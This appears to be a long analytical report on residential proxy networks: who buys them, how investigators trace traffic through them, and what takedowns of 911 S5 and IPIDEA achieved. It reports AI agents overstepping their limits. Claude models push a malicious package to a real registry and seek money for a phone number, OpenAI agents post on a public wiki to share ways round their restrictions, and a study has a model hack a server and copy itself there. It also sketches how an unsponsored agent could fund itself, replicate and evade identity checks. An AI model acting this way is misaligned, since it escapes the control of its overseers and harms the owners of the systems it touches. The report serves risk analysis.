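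Lawful scraping may still be unwelcome. A shop that blocks data-centre addresses often does so to keep scrapers out, and a company that switches to home addresses is getting round that block. Credential thieves use the same technique, and the shop cannot at first tell them apart from the company.

AI companies are now major customers too, because training a language model takes an enormous amount of text and other material from the web. Proxyway, a site that reviews proxy and scraping services, found in its *Web Scraping API Report 2025* (2025) that model training still generated most of the traffic, even though the industry had begun talking mostly about agents. A later Proxyway article counts AI companies among the biggest buyers of web data and reports that buyers now ask where a seller's addresses come from, which few did some years ago.

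### What passes through the exit nodes

It is unclear how much of this traffic is criminal, because the two research teams that have studied it on a large scale could not inspect the contents of most of it.

Huang and colleagues ran exit nodes in the United States and China for PacketStream, IPRoyal and Honeygain, and recorded 116 million connections between June and December 2022. Most of the traffic was web traffic, and the 100 most visited domain names accounted for nearly 65% of everything relayed. The top 1,000 included 328 shopping sites and 219 sites for business and consumer services.

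They judged most of the traffic to popular sites suspicious, partly because of the proxies' price. A VPN cost about $6 a month with no data limit, while IPRoyal charged its proxy customers $7 for one gigabyte, so someone who only wanted privacy would have little reason to choose the proxy. This is a good argument that these weren't ordinary private users, but it doesn't distinguish thieves from price monitors, because both would pay the higher price and visit large shops repeatedly.

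Synthient studied traffic leaving Popa devices, which served both NetNut and IPIDEA. In May it recorded about 9.2 million domains and subdomains. Most of these received hardly any traffic, and most of the traffic went to targets such as Ticketmaster, Google and Walmart. In Synthient's breakdown by category, streaming and media made up 41% of the total and advertising 9.3%. The company concludes that most proxy traffic supports abuse of banks, advertising networks and online shops.

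The advertising part of that conclusion seems well founded, since few honest businesses need to load advertisements in bulk through strangers' television boxes. The streaming part is less certain, because Synthient infers "with moderate confidence" that much of the traffic is a mixture of scraping, credential stuffing and automated activity, and a company gathering video to train a model would produce traffic much like one of these. Synthient also sells tools for detecting proxies, so it has a commercial reason to stress the threat.

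The mix of traffic can also change quickly. In February, traffic from one of IPIDEA's SDKs had gone mostly to advertising fraud, attacks on devices in the home, and credential stuffing against Comcast's mail server. Synthient attributes the difference from Popa to the influence of single high-paying clients. If one customer can reshape a network's traffic, a month's sample from one network is weak evidence about the whole market. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of traffic that is criminal.

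### Have AI agents quadrupled demand?

*Five of the web's biggest data-scraping brands* (Amir, 2026) reports a claim by Source, the relaunched Oxylabs, that AI agents have increased demand for its services fourfold. The group also includes Decodo, Webshare, ScrapingBee and Honeygain. As a newly relaunched company, Source has an incentive to associate itself with AI agents. It also sells scraping tools and other kinds of proxy, so demand for home connections may not have risen fourfold.

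Synthient calls this marketing "AI washing". It accepts that AI brings the industry significant revenue, but says nearly all the large sellers now lead their branding with AI, as IPIDEA did before Google acted against it. A seller whose traffic is largely advertising fraud would have a motive to emphasize AI instead.

Sundvall and Brunsdon, who collaborated with Synthient, are more inclined to believe that AI creates demand for residential proxies, and they call scraping for AI training a major driver of it. Their evidence comes from DNS lookups on the networks of Infoblox's business customers. Monthly lookups of domains linked to residential proxies rose from nearly 400 billion in January 2025 to over 500 billion in April 2026. The most common service was Bright Data, which advertises itself for AI scraping and appeared on more than half of the customers' networks.

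This is only indirect evidence about buyers, because the lookups come from devices inside those companies that carry proxy software. More exit nodes would raise the number even if demand stayed flat. Growth of about 25% in fifteen months is also far less than a quadrupling, though Source may have measured something quite different.

The traffic that websites receive provides another check. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises an analysis by the security firm Human Security of more than a quadrillion online interactions in 2025. AI-driven traffic nearly tripled that year. Traffic from agents and AI-operated browsers grew much faster than traffic from training crawlers but remained a tiny percentage of the total. More than 95% of the AI-driven traffic went to retail, streaming and travel sites, which overlap considerably with the sites that Synthient saw Popa's customers visiting.

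The fourfold rise that Source claims would fit those figures if it started from a small base, but Source is a seller and its number is unconfirmed. Agent use could also have grown a good deal between the end of 2025 and October 2026, and any count of this kind may miss agents that successfully pass for households. Most likely, AI has substantially raised demand for web data, training accounts for most of it so far, and agents are a fast-growing minority.

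These commercial agents also differ from the agents that worry people most because a company can answer for what they do. When a shopping assistant compares flights through a proxy, for example, a company has opened the proxy account and pays the bill.

### What an agent without a sponsor would need

An autonomous agent with no such company behind it would have to find its own place to run. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how this might work. The agent earns money online and receives it in a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with the right cryptographic key can control without verifying their identity. It pays for computing, storage and use of a language model from the wallet, and keeps a reserve for bad periods. Once its savings exceed the cost of making a copy of itself, it rents another server and installs the copy there. The paper argues that this is no longer purely speculative,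 because the components already exist.

The wallet only lets the agent hold money. To spend it, the agent may need an email address, perhaps a phone number, a payment account and an account with a cloud company. Cloud companies have good reasons to screen new customers, because fraudsters also want servers they can use before being billed.

Here a home IP address could help an agent running on a rented server, which would otherwise have to apply from a data-centre address. A proxy could also place the agent in the country where the payment card was issued. An agent that opened many accounts could use a different address for each, so that the provider couldn't link them by address alone. Sundvall and Brunsdon list getting past fraud detection and verification controls among the main attractions of residential proxies for attackers. It is harder to establish how much weight a particular cloud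 company gives to the address, and publishing its screening rules would help the people it wants to keep out.

A home internet connection doesn't satisfy a request for identity documents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that buy and sell things, notes that the rules on customer checks in finance assume a human account holder. It proposes that whoever launches an agent should pass the check and have their legal identity bound to the agent, which would count only as an automated process. An agent with no such sponsor would need a stolen, bought or forged identity, an accomplice, or a seller that doesn't check identity.

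Sellers that don't ask who their customers are may not care much about their IP addresses either. *Self-Sovereign Agent* expects these agents to depend on services that accept digital or cryptocurrency payments, and a host that takes anonymous payment has little reason to turn away data-centre traffic. So residential proxies would matter mainly with the providers in between, which judge applicants by signals such as IP address, email and card but don't verify their identity. How much an agent would gain from renting home connections depends largely on how large this middle group is.

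An agent must pay for a proxy before using it to open accounts, so it must already have some money and somewhere to run. It would also have to choose a seller with lax customer checks, or face the kind of identity check it was trying to avoid elsewhere.

### Why the home devices themselves are not enough

Television boxes are too weak to run a capable language model, so an AI agent that controlled a million of them would still need servers. A model with 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up about 13.5 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter. A cheap television box usually has one to four gigabytes of memory, and Android uses some of that.

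Splitting a model across many boxes doesn't make this practical, because the boxes would have to exchange intermediate results over home connections for every word the model produced, and any of them might go offline when somebody switched off the television. A hijacked computer with a powerful graphics card would be far more useful, but such computers are a small part of the supply in earlier counts of exit nodes.

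QTFY divided addresses and computing in the same way. It used hijacked devices as nodes in its relay network. Its scanning system, which processed more than two million tasks on a single day in 2024, ran primarily on leased servers outside China, according to the FBI, NSA and CNMF. An AI agent would probably have to do something similar, running on rented or stolen servers and using home devices, if at all, for their addresses.

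### People using AI through fraudulent accounts

People are behind the best-documented cases of mass account creation around AI. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its language model, Claude. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a common and legitimate technique, but Anthropic's terms forbid this use and the company doesn't offer commercial access in China.

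The three campaigns produced more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 700 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says that the companies got in through "proxy services", by which it means services that resell access to the model itself. These services open large numbers of accounts, spread their customers' requests across them and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A residential proxy provides only a network connection, so its customer would still need an account to use the model.

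American agencies call these resellers "transfer stations". A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (September 2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies and describes several further routes, such as cloud providers and intermediaries that remove information about the user. Some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The trade is evidently large. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a different figure in its summary, over 10,800, presumably because the two numbers measure different things.

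Anthropic's description of the campaigns doesn't mention home connections. It would make sense for the resellers to have used them, because 20,000 sign-ups from a handful of IP addresses would be easy to spot. But Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says were the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Someone who gets in through a student discount scheme has exploited a lenient check on status, and a convincing IP address may have contributed very little.

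The case shows that determined organisations could open thousands of accounts at a company that was trying to prevent it. But they had staff and money, and could have a person deal with any check that a script could not pass. An agent working alone would not have that help.

People also use AI systems to commit more ordinary crimes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) collects cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, influence operations and scams. In such cases, a person uses the AI system as a tool and can buy a proxy subscription in the usual way.

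### Agents following orders

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) also tested whether an agent can spread to new machines when instructed to. Researchers gave the agent a single prompt, instructing it to break into a target server, obtain login credentials and start a second agent to install a full copy of the model there. Nobody intervened after that, and the researchers had switched off the step at which a person normally approves each command.

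The study's open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were four versions of Qwen, a Chinese model family, ranging from 27 billion to 122 billion parameters. The second agent chose how to transfer the files and set up the software, then checked that the new copy answered requests, because copying the files to the disk was not enough.

This design leaves out everything that a residential proxy would help with. The agent didn't need an email account, a card or a cloud company's approval, because it took over a computer that somebody else was paying for. An agent with that ability might skip the rental market, which would make the security of servers more important than that of television boxes, though it might still have reason to disguise where its attacks came from. The agent in the test was instructed to attack a designated target, so the result is evidence about ability, not about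 whether an agent would attempt this unprompted.

Android Authority reports an accidental case that comes closer to the account problem. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside evaluator, left Claude models with a live internet connection during security exercises, and the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. One model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to get money to pay for a phone number while working to upload a malicious package to the public registry from which Python programmers download code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, exposing a security company's credentials.

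Although it is a single incident, the attempt to buy a phone number shows an obstacle that a residential proxy would not have removed. The model could already reach the registry over its existing network connection, but it had no phone number and no money to buy one.

### Agents acting on their own

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by collusion.wiki in September 2026, describes the clearest public example of agents going beyond their instructions on the open internet. It reports about 18,000 posts, mostly on a little-used German wiki, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI had meant the agents to read the internet but not write to it. During a timed task that involved looking up information online, they used the wiki to share answers and advice on getting round their restrictions. According to the investigators, the agents connected through Tor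 and data-centre addresses and seem to have obtained disposable email addresses.

OpenAI set these agents' task and supplied their computing power, but the agents departed from its intentions in how they carried out the task. The investigators could read what the agents posted but not their internal reasoning, so the motives remain partly a guess. The agents found anonymous addresses of the cheaper, more recognisable kind, which apparently worked well enough on an obscure wiki. A bank or a cloud company would be much more likely to refuse such addresses.

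No public case appears to involve an agent using residential proxies on its own initiative. Such cases could go unnoticed, however, because a website the agent visited would record a household's IP address, and the site's operators might never investigate further. The OpenAI agents were discovered because they left thousands of messages where anyone could read them.

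## Can the person behind a proxied connection be found?

The person behind a proxied connection can sometimes be found, though rarely from the IP address alone. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), a joint advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in nine other countries, names a company that ran a network of hijacked devices and the hacking group that used it. For this reason, the advisory's preferred word for traffic sent through such devices, "deniable", seems better than the common "unattributable", which implies that no one can establish which person or organisation was behind it.

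An investigator has three separate tasks: detecting that a connection is proxied, finding the gateway behind it, and identifying the customer who sent the traffic. A website may detect a proxy from timing alone without learning anything about the customer. Researchers have become quite good at finding proxy companies' servers, but identifying the customer is much harder because it usually requires records that only the proxy company or a payment firm ever held.

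### From the website to the home device

An investigation starts with the destination site's logs, which normally show the connecting IP address, the time and what the visitor did. The site may also have an email address, a delivery address or details of the browser, all of which come from the customer and pass through the relay unchanged. If someone uses the same email address for two frauds, investigators can use it to link them even though the connections were proxied.

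The IP address leads to an internet provider, which can name the subscriber if investigators obtain a legal order. The provider needs the exact time of the connection, because addresses move between households. Where subscribers share an address through carrier-grade NAT, it also needs the connection's source port number, which many sites don't log. Investigators can't identify the subscriber this way if the site or the provider has already deleted its records. Even with complete records, they get only the name of a householder who probably did nothing wrong.

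The FBI warns that the household's IP address "will not be linked to the offender". Investigators can still examine the device in the home that serves as the exit node, find the proxy software and see which servers it contacts. They are unlikely to find the customer's own address on it, because the exit node does not need that address to relay traffic.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2022) describes how the FBI investigated RSOCKS, a Russian service that rented out hacked devices. With permission, investigators replaced infected devices at three victims' premises with government-controlled computers. RSOCKS broke into all three, which let investigators watch three of its exit nodes from the inside.

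Fast rotation slows this part of the investigation. A password attack spread over a thousand homes could involve dozens of internet providers in many countries, and few police forces would send requests to all of them. But the homes all contact servers belonging to the same proxy network, so investigators may be able to find some of those servers with the help of just one householder. Rotation is much more effective at getting around a website's blocklist than at hiding the network.

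### Finding the servers

*Exit Signs* (van Rijswijk-Deij, 2026) is the most systematic search so far. It covers user-installed software from 17 proxy providers. The researchers reverse-engineered the software to learn how exit nodes find the servers that send them customers' traffic. Ten providers assigned a server on request, though five of them required the software to authenticate first. The researchers collected server addresses by imitating the software and sending repeated requests, and by searching for digital certificates specific to each provider. They found 3,900 addresses over eight months.

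They then compared this list with flow data from a large academic network. Flow data records which addresses exchanged traffic and when, but not the contents. About 80% of the institutions connected to the network had exit nodes. The method identifies the side of the proxy system that connects to the home devices. This may be separate from the gateway that customers use, as it was at NetNut.

Investigators can also become customers of the proxy service. RSOCKS gave each buyer a list of addresses and ports on its own backend servers. The FBI made its first undercover purchase in early 2017, which identified about 325,000 compromised devices, and used its purchases to map the servers. The authorities announced in June 2022, more than five years later, that they had dismantled the network, so other steps evidently took longer than finding the servers.

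A proxy company's operators are easier to identify than its customers because they have to keep a business running, while a customer might need only one account for a week. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Wang* (2023), the indictment of the man accused of running 911 S5, he controlled about 150 servers and leased around 76 of them from American companies. Prosecutors also list his domains, bank accounts and shell companies, and say he and two others paid the server companies over three years.

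Security researchers can sometimes identify a proxy network's operator without legal powers. On 19 June 2026, three security firms published similar findings connecting NetNut to the Popa botnet, and the FBI seized NetNut about two weeks later (Krebs, 2026, *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*). NetNut belonged to a company listed on Nasdaq, so its owner was easy to identify once the firms had made the technical link. The firms did not name the people who had rented the connections.

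Networks that governments use can be harder to map. The NCSC describes a typical one in which the attacker connects to an entry node, often a rented virtual server, and the traffic passes through several compromised devices before leaving from one near the target. An investigator who starts at the exit may find only another hijacked router, and then has to trace that router's traffic too.

### From the gateway to the customer

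A complete gateway log would mostly answer the question, because it would link a customer's account and address to a destination and a time. Some services, such as Doppelganger, advertise that they don't monitor their customers. A seller may keep more records than it advertises, if only to bill by the gigabyte or settle complaints, but a record of total data used would not show which customer visited a particular bank's website.

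Even a good log may not contain the customer's own address, because the customer can connect to the gateway through Tor, a VPN or another proxy. Investigators then have to start again with that service.

Investigators can sometimes trace a connection even when logs are missing. The company hosting the gateway, or a network that carries its traffic, may have flow data showing who connected to it. Investigators could compare the times of those connections with the times of the attack. This would work best for a long connection through a gateway with little other traffic. If the gateway handles thousands of customers at once, it would be difficult to match one of them to a single login.

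If a customer buys from a reseller, the company that runs the gateway may have records only of the reseller's account, in which case investigators also need the reseller's records to identify the customer. If the reseller has closed or is in a country that won't cooperate, investigators may learn only the reseller's name. A single device can also serve several sellers, as the XCPE boxes did, so an investigator who has one may first have to work out which service carried the traffic.

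Investigations that cross borders take longer, even when the countries cooperate. Servers that spread SocksEscort's malware were in France, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Romania and the United States. Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026) describes investigators meeting several times in The Hague and preparing orders for several countries to carry out on the same day. Police will do this for a service as large as SocksEscort, but they are unlikely to do it to identify one person who stole a few hundred dollars.

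Payment is often the best remaining lead. SocksEscort's customers could pay anonymously in cryptocurrency, through a platform that investigators suspect SocksEscort's operators also ran. But Bitcoin and many other cryptocurrencies record every transfer publicly, and investigators can trace the money to an exchange that checked its customer's identity. Europol provided this kind of tracing in the SocksEscort case. Tracing fails if the customer used an exchange that didn't check identities, or if the customer's money was mixed with other people's along the way. Some customers are less careful, and 911 S5 also accepted payment through certain credit card processors.

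The 911 S5 indictment contains an unusually complete example of tracing a proxied connection to its buyer. Prosecutors say that a person known to the grand jury paid the service in Bitcoin in January 2021. On about 16 March, malware hidden in a free VPN program infected a Lenovo laptop in Frisco, Texas. In April the buyer connected through that laptop's address five times. Prosecutors could therefore link the buyer and the payment to the connections and the laptop, even though the buyer had paid in cryptocurrency and the laptop's owner did not know it was being used.

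The example shows that the records can be good enough, but it may not show that police identified an unknown criminal. The indictment does not identify the purchaser, who could have been a fraudster who later talked to investigators, or an undercover agent whom they already knew.

### Have customers been prosecuted?

It is hard to find a public prosecution of a proxy customer whom police identified from a seized service's records. The U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* describes enormous fraud by customers but names none who was charged.

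In that case the investigation began with customers and led to the operator. People in Ghana and the United States used 911 S5 addresses and stolen credit cards to place about 2,525 fraudulent orders, worth $5.5 million, with an online shop for the American military. Fraud checks and investigators stopped most of the orders, and the actual loss was about $254,000. Investigators discovered the scheme and identified the proxy service it used, but the department doesn't explain how. Orders for physical goods need a delivery address, which may have helped more than any network record.

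The same case shows that a list of a service's addresses can be used to detect proxied connections after the fact. The American government estimates that about 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims, with losses of more than $5.9 billion, came from addresses that 911 S5 had compromised. Matching claims to those addresses doesn't identify the claimants, and some matches could be false, because people living at a compromised address may have filed genuine claims of their own.

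SocksEscort should be a better test of what seized servers contain. It had about 124,000 users, and an FBI official said the bureau planned to use the servers to pursue other criminal activity, according to The Record. In CyberScoop's *Authorities takedown global proxy network SocksEscort*, Chris Formosa of Lumen's research team says access to a network's backend can yield "a lot of intelligence on other threat actors". He also says the service marketed itself only to cybercriminals, which would make its customer list more useful to investigators than that of a seller with many lawful clients.

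No prosecution of a SocksEscort customer appears to have become public since the seizure in March 2026, but nine months is a short time for a cross-border fraud investigation. The payment platform took in just over €5 million, or about €40 per user, so most accounts were probably small, and some people may have held several. Police would have to choose a few targets from the list.

The shortage of public cases is weak evidence that customers are safe, because prosecutors charge people with fraud or hacking and have little reason to mention that a proxy company's database provided the first clue. Still, if seized records had led to many arrests, the agencies that seized them would probably have said so. An ordinary customer's main protection seems to be the large number of other customers.

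### How governments name hackers who use home connections

Governments have repeatedly named state-backed groups that hid behind other people's devices. They can do this without tracing the connection through each machine, because a group's targets, software and habits may identify it.

On 12 January 2024 Microsoft detected an intrusion into its corporate systems by Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers had guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication. They made few attempts and sent them through residential proxies to avoid triggering limits on failed logins. They then gave applications they controlled permission to read employees' mailboxes.

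The addresses changed so quickly that Microsoft considered it infeasible to detect the attack by searching for known bad ones. Its investigators instead used logs of mailbox activity and their extensive knowledge of the group to recognise how the intruders behaved after logging in, which the proxy could not disguise. In this case, specialists had followed the group for years and the victim had excellent logs. Investigators would have much less to work with if a first-time fraudster attacked a small shop.

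Other public attributions concern groups that used botnets of hijacked equipment:

- The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* attributes the KV Botnet, made up of hundreds of American home and small-office routers, to the Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon. The group used it to hide the origin of attacks on critical infrastructure.
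- The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* attributes a botnet of more than 200,000 devices to hackers known as Flax Typhoon, who worked for Integrity Technology Group in Beijing.
- The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* names Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, as the user of another network of hundreds of routers.

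Help Net Security's *Compromised everyday devices power Chinese cyber espionage operations* (2026) reports that the European Union later sanctioned Integrity Technology Group for its role in attacks that compromised more than 65,000 devices in six member states. Attributing an attack can therefore have consequences even when nobody can be arrested.

These cases are good evidence against the label "unattributable", but they are less informative about customers of a commercial proxy service. Unlike a customer who rents access, a group that controls its own botnet leaves traces in the malware and control servers as well as in its attacks. The NCSC also warns that several groups may share one network and that some networks carry legitimate customers' browsing. Identifying a network's operator may therefore reveal little about who used it at a given time.

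Governments also name a country, company or military unit more often than an individual, and they can rely on intelligence they never publish. A criminal court needs evidence about a specific person, and the defence must be able to challenge it. Because governments announce only their successes, outsiders don't know how many attacks through home connections governments have failed to attribute.

### What happens to the householder

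The records identify only the householder until somebody finds the proxy customer. Whittaker warns that people whose connections carry criminal traffic may get a visit from the FBI. Websites may flag their IP address as suspicious, and a family may not know why its bank keeps rejecting its logins. Their internet provider may also cut them off until they fix the problem.

Sundvall and Brunsdon point out that businesses face this problem too. If someone attacks another company through an exit node on a firm's network, the victim's investigators will correctly identify that firm as the source. The firm then has to prove that it was only a conduit, which takes time, creates legal exposure and can damage its reputation. More than 65% of Infoblox's cloud security customers had looked up domains connected with residential proxies in 2026, including over 60% of those in government and banking. A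 lookup doesn't prove that anyone relayed traffic, but many organisations could face such questions.

A household has fewer ways to prove the same thing. An infected television box probably keeps no record of the customers it served. A worried owner who throws the box away loses the best evidence that somebody else could have sent the traffic.

Investigators can't assume that someone who installed proxy software knew what it did. After van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues found exit nodes on the academic network, they helped notify 72 educational institutions, and 47 replied. Some of the software had come bundled with other programs. Some had spread through synchronised browser profiles, which copy a user's extensions from one computer to another, so a person could have an exit node on a work computer without installing it there.

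No one knows how often police wrongly suspect a householder. In the 911 S5 indictment, prosecutors treated the owners of the infected computers as victims and identified them only by their initials, but by then the prosecutors understood how the service worked. The risk is greater early in an inquiry, when an investigator may have a name and address but not yet know that a proxy was involved. Recognising proxied traffic early would therefore protect innocent people even if it never led to the proxy service's customer.

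### If the customer is an AI agent

No public case shows investigators tracing a residential proxy account to an autonomous agent, so what follows is reasoning from the records described above.

The early part of the trail would be the same. The site would log a household's address, the provider would name the householder, and the exit node would lead to the proxy network. But at the customer's account, investigators might find a cryptocurrency wallet and a disposable email address that the agent had set up for itself, with no person's name behind them. If the agent had passed an identity check with stolen documents, the name on the account would belong to another victim.

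The threat of arrest would not deter the agent, but it could deter the people who launch agents, rent servers to them or sell them accounts. Whoever started the agent may also have left records from before it began hiding its activity. For instance, a public blockchain would indefinitely preserve the first transfer into the agent's wallet. If the agent earned that money, its clients may have kept its messages and invoices.

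An agent also has to run on a computer to do anything at all, while a human fraudster can stay offline for a month. If the agent rents a server, the hosting company has an account, payment records and the machine itself, which might contain the agent's instructions and a more detailed history of its work than most human criminals keep. If the agent has broken into the server instead, the hosting records lead to another innocent owner, but investigators can still examine the machine.

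An agent's use of a commercial model could leave the most revealing record, because the agent sends the provider the text it is working on, perhaps including its plans and the websites it intends to visit. Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese companies show that a provider can connect accounts to an organisation even when access goes through resellers. An agent running an open-weight model on its own server would leave no such record with a provider, so investigators would depend more on the hosting company.

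If an AI agent is using the proxy, investigators might succeed without identifying whoever launched it. They need a name to take a fraudster to court, but they could stop an agent by finding and shutting down its server. That would fail if the agent had copies running with other hosting providers. An agent could also open new accounts in minutes, while legal requests between countries can take months, so investigators would need to link its accounts before the records expired.

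Agents may also be careless, like the ones that identified themselves as OpenAI's on a public wiki. As far as anyone can tell, those agents were not trying very hard to hide, and a more capable agent that was trying might avoid this mistake. It would still have to keep its payments, hosting, model access and writing habits separate for as long as it operated, and a proxy would not help with any of those.

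## What did the takedowns from 911 S5 to XCPE achieve?

Takedowns have closed some proxy services and badly damaged others, but they have removed far fewer home connections from the market than their announcements suggest. Police and technology companies have mostly targeted the websites where customers pay and the servers that control the devices. They have less often removed the proxy software from the devices, and other sellers were often already renting out the same ones.

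### 911 S5 and its closure in 2022

911 S5 sold access to home computers running Windows. The U.S. Department of Justice says that YunHe Wang, a Chinese national, built the network from 2014 by distributing free VPN programs such as MaskVPN and DewVPN, and by using services that bundled his malware with pirated software. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that 911 had long bought installations through "pay-per-install" schemes, some of which it ran itself. These schemes paid affiliates to slip the proxy software onto a computer along with something the user wanted. 911 maintained that its exit nodes all belonged to people who had chosen to install its free VPN.

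The American government counted more than 19 million IP addresses on the infected computers, including 613,841 in the United States. That total covers about eight years. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that 911 was advertising a little over 200,000 addresses for rent just before it closed. Takedown announcements tend to give the cumulative figure, which is a poor measure of how many connections customers have lost.

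Prosecutors say Wang received about $99 million from selling access to the hijacked addresses between 2018 and July 2022. The government links a much larger sum in fraud to those addresses, including the $5.9 billion in false unemployment claims described earlier. It also estimates that more than 47,000 applications to a disaster loan programme came from them. Even if some of these matches are wrong, 911's customers probably made much more from the network than they paid for it.

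The company itself, not the police, closed 911 S5 in July 2022. Krebs on Security published its investigation of the service that month, and within hours the company stopped accepting payments and new customers, saying it was reviewing existing ones. It shut down permanently on 28 July. The company said that a hacker had tampered with customers' balances and then destroyed its data and backups (Krebs on Security, 2022). The only account of the hack is the company's own, and 911 had an obvious reason to disappear once its methods were public.

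### Where 911's customers went

911's closure caused a shortage. Two of its main competitors, VIP72 and LuxSocks, had disappeared within the previous year. Customers turned to SocksEscort, which had only about 14,000 hacked computers and soon blocked new registrations because it could not meet demand. People on crime forums complained that nothing else matched 911 for price and convenience.

A replacement appeared about two months later. *Big Socks to Fill*, by Spur, a company that tracks proxy services, describes PIA S5 Proxy, which advertised directly to former 911 customers and had a strikingly similar interface. Customers could again choose an address by location and internet provider, at roughly the old price, and pay in cryptocurrency without being vetted. The exit nodes belonged to IPIDEA's network, which then had over 2.2 million active addresses. Spur considered PIA S5 Proxy at least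 three times as large as 911 had ever been.

IPIDEA's operators, or a reseller working with them, could serve 911's customers without infecting a new set of Windows computers. They already had the devices and needed only a shopfront those customers would recognise. Riley Kilmer, Spur's co-founder, had predicted in July 2022 that a new player would eventually appear. She also expected fraud attempts to continue through services that would be easier to monitor, because 911's addresses had been unusually clean. No published measurement seems to show whether fraud fell during the gap.

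### The attempted revival and the arrest

Prosecutors say Wang later tried to rebuild the business as Clourouter.io. Closing the 911 website had not removed its malware from customers' VPN programs, so he would still have had infected computers to build on. The Department of Justice says it closed the remaining backdoors only in May 2024, almost two years after the service shut.

Singapore police arrested Wang on 24 May 2024 at the request of the United States. Authorities in Singapore, the United States, Thailand and Germany searched homes and seized assets worth about $30 million. They also seized 23 domains and more than 70 servers belonging to the old service and its successor. On 28 May the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Wang, two associates and three companies.

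The criminal case against Wang has moved slowly. *Wang Yunhe v Attorney-General* (2026), a Singapore Court of Appeal judgment, records that he was still in custody awaiting the hearing that will decide whether Singapore can extradite him. He had challenged the seizure of 12 of the 50 items police took when they arrested him, including phones, flash drives and bank cards. A magistrate and a High Court judge ruled against him, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his final appeal on 9 July 2026 and published its reasons on 4 August. By then he had spent more than two years in custody without an American trial, and the charges against him remain unproven.

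The 2024 operation apparently ended the attempt to revive 911 and cost its alleged operator a lot of money. It could do little about the proxies that 911's former customers were using, because those customers had moved to other networks long before.

### IPIDEA, January 2026

Google's action in January 2026 was therefore partly aimed at 911's successor. Google worked with partners including Cloudflare, Spur and Lumen (iTnews, *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network*). It took down domains that controlled the devices and others that marketed the service (Fisher, 2026, *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network*). It also gave other companies technical details of the SDKs and set Play Protect to remove apps that contained them. Google said this had reduced the pool by millions of devices (Paganini, 2026, *Google targets IPIDEA in crackdown on global residential proxy networks*).

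IPIDEA was back at nearly half its former strength within hours of the takedown, according to CyberScoop's *Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow*. The estimate comes from Lumen, which can observe traffic crossing its own large network. Lumen took part in the takedown, so it had no incentive to understate its effect.

Lumen's *Symbiotic parasites the modern proxy ecosystem* puts the longer-lasting losses at about a third of IPIDEA's traffic and a quarter of its devices. The operators were testing new control servers in late March and had moved most devices to them by mid-May. In early July, a little over five months after Google's takedown, the botnet passed its old size. It then had close to ten million addresses a day, about six million more than immediately after the takedown.

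Bitsight's count of IPIDEA exit nodes dropped to zero by 1 February and stayed there for 24 days because, Santos explains, Bitsight's own proxy accounts had run out of data and it couldn't buy more while IPIDEA's websites were offline. An observer could easily mistake such a drop for the collapse of the network. Other customers presumably couldn't buy more data either, so the takedown did interrupt their access.

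Bitsight regained access on about 25 February and found 2.24 million exit nodes on the first day. Santos describes this as a return to the pre-takedown level, although it is a fifth below the 2.8 million peak he gives for the group. Lumen measured a similar shortfall by a different method, which makes both figures more believable.

Meanwhile, many of the devices were available through other proxy companies. On 15 February Bitsight found at least 429,687 addresses with Vo1d infections among those companies' exit nodes, more than the 302,238 it had seen at IPIDEA the day before the takedown. Santos concludes that the botnet's operators redirected the devices to their other wholesale customers. He may be right, but he doesn't say how many of these infections the other companies already had before January, and some of the devices could have been in several pools all along. IPinfo's *Inside the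 Residential Proxy Underground*, based on monitoring of more than 110 providers, reports that roughly nine in ten IPIDEA addresses also appeared in competitors' pools, both before and after the takedown.

The takedown affected some other networks. Popa, NetNut's botnet, shrank by about 15% and never fully recovered. Jaguar, a botnet run by a Chinese company, lost a significant number of devices between February and May. Lumen attributes this loss to disruption of the malware distribution that Jaguar shared with IPIDEA. Kookeey, another large Chinese service, did not shrink.

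About a month after the takedown, and probably because of it, G3Proxy's operators moved all their control servers, most of which had been in the United States, to Chinese address space. Lumen believes they did this to make another disruption harder. An American court order would have much less effect there, so a takedown can leave the remaining networks better protected.

### How sellers replace lost devices

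In July, Google offered an explanation for IPIDEA's apparent resilience. It found that proxy companies buy capacity from competitors when they lose their own devices, and in effect become resellers.

This is technically simple because customers connect only to the gateway. A company that has lost its exit nodes can set its gateway to forward requests to another company's servers, which pass them to that company's exit nodes. Customers keep the same username, software and bill. The first company must now pay for capacity that its botnet used to supply, so its profit per gigabyte should fall, but it keeps its customers while it rebuilds.

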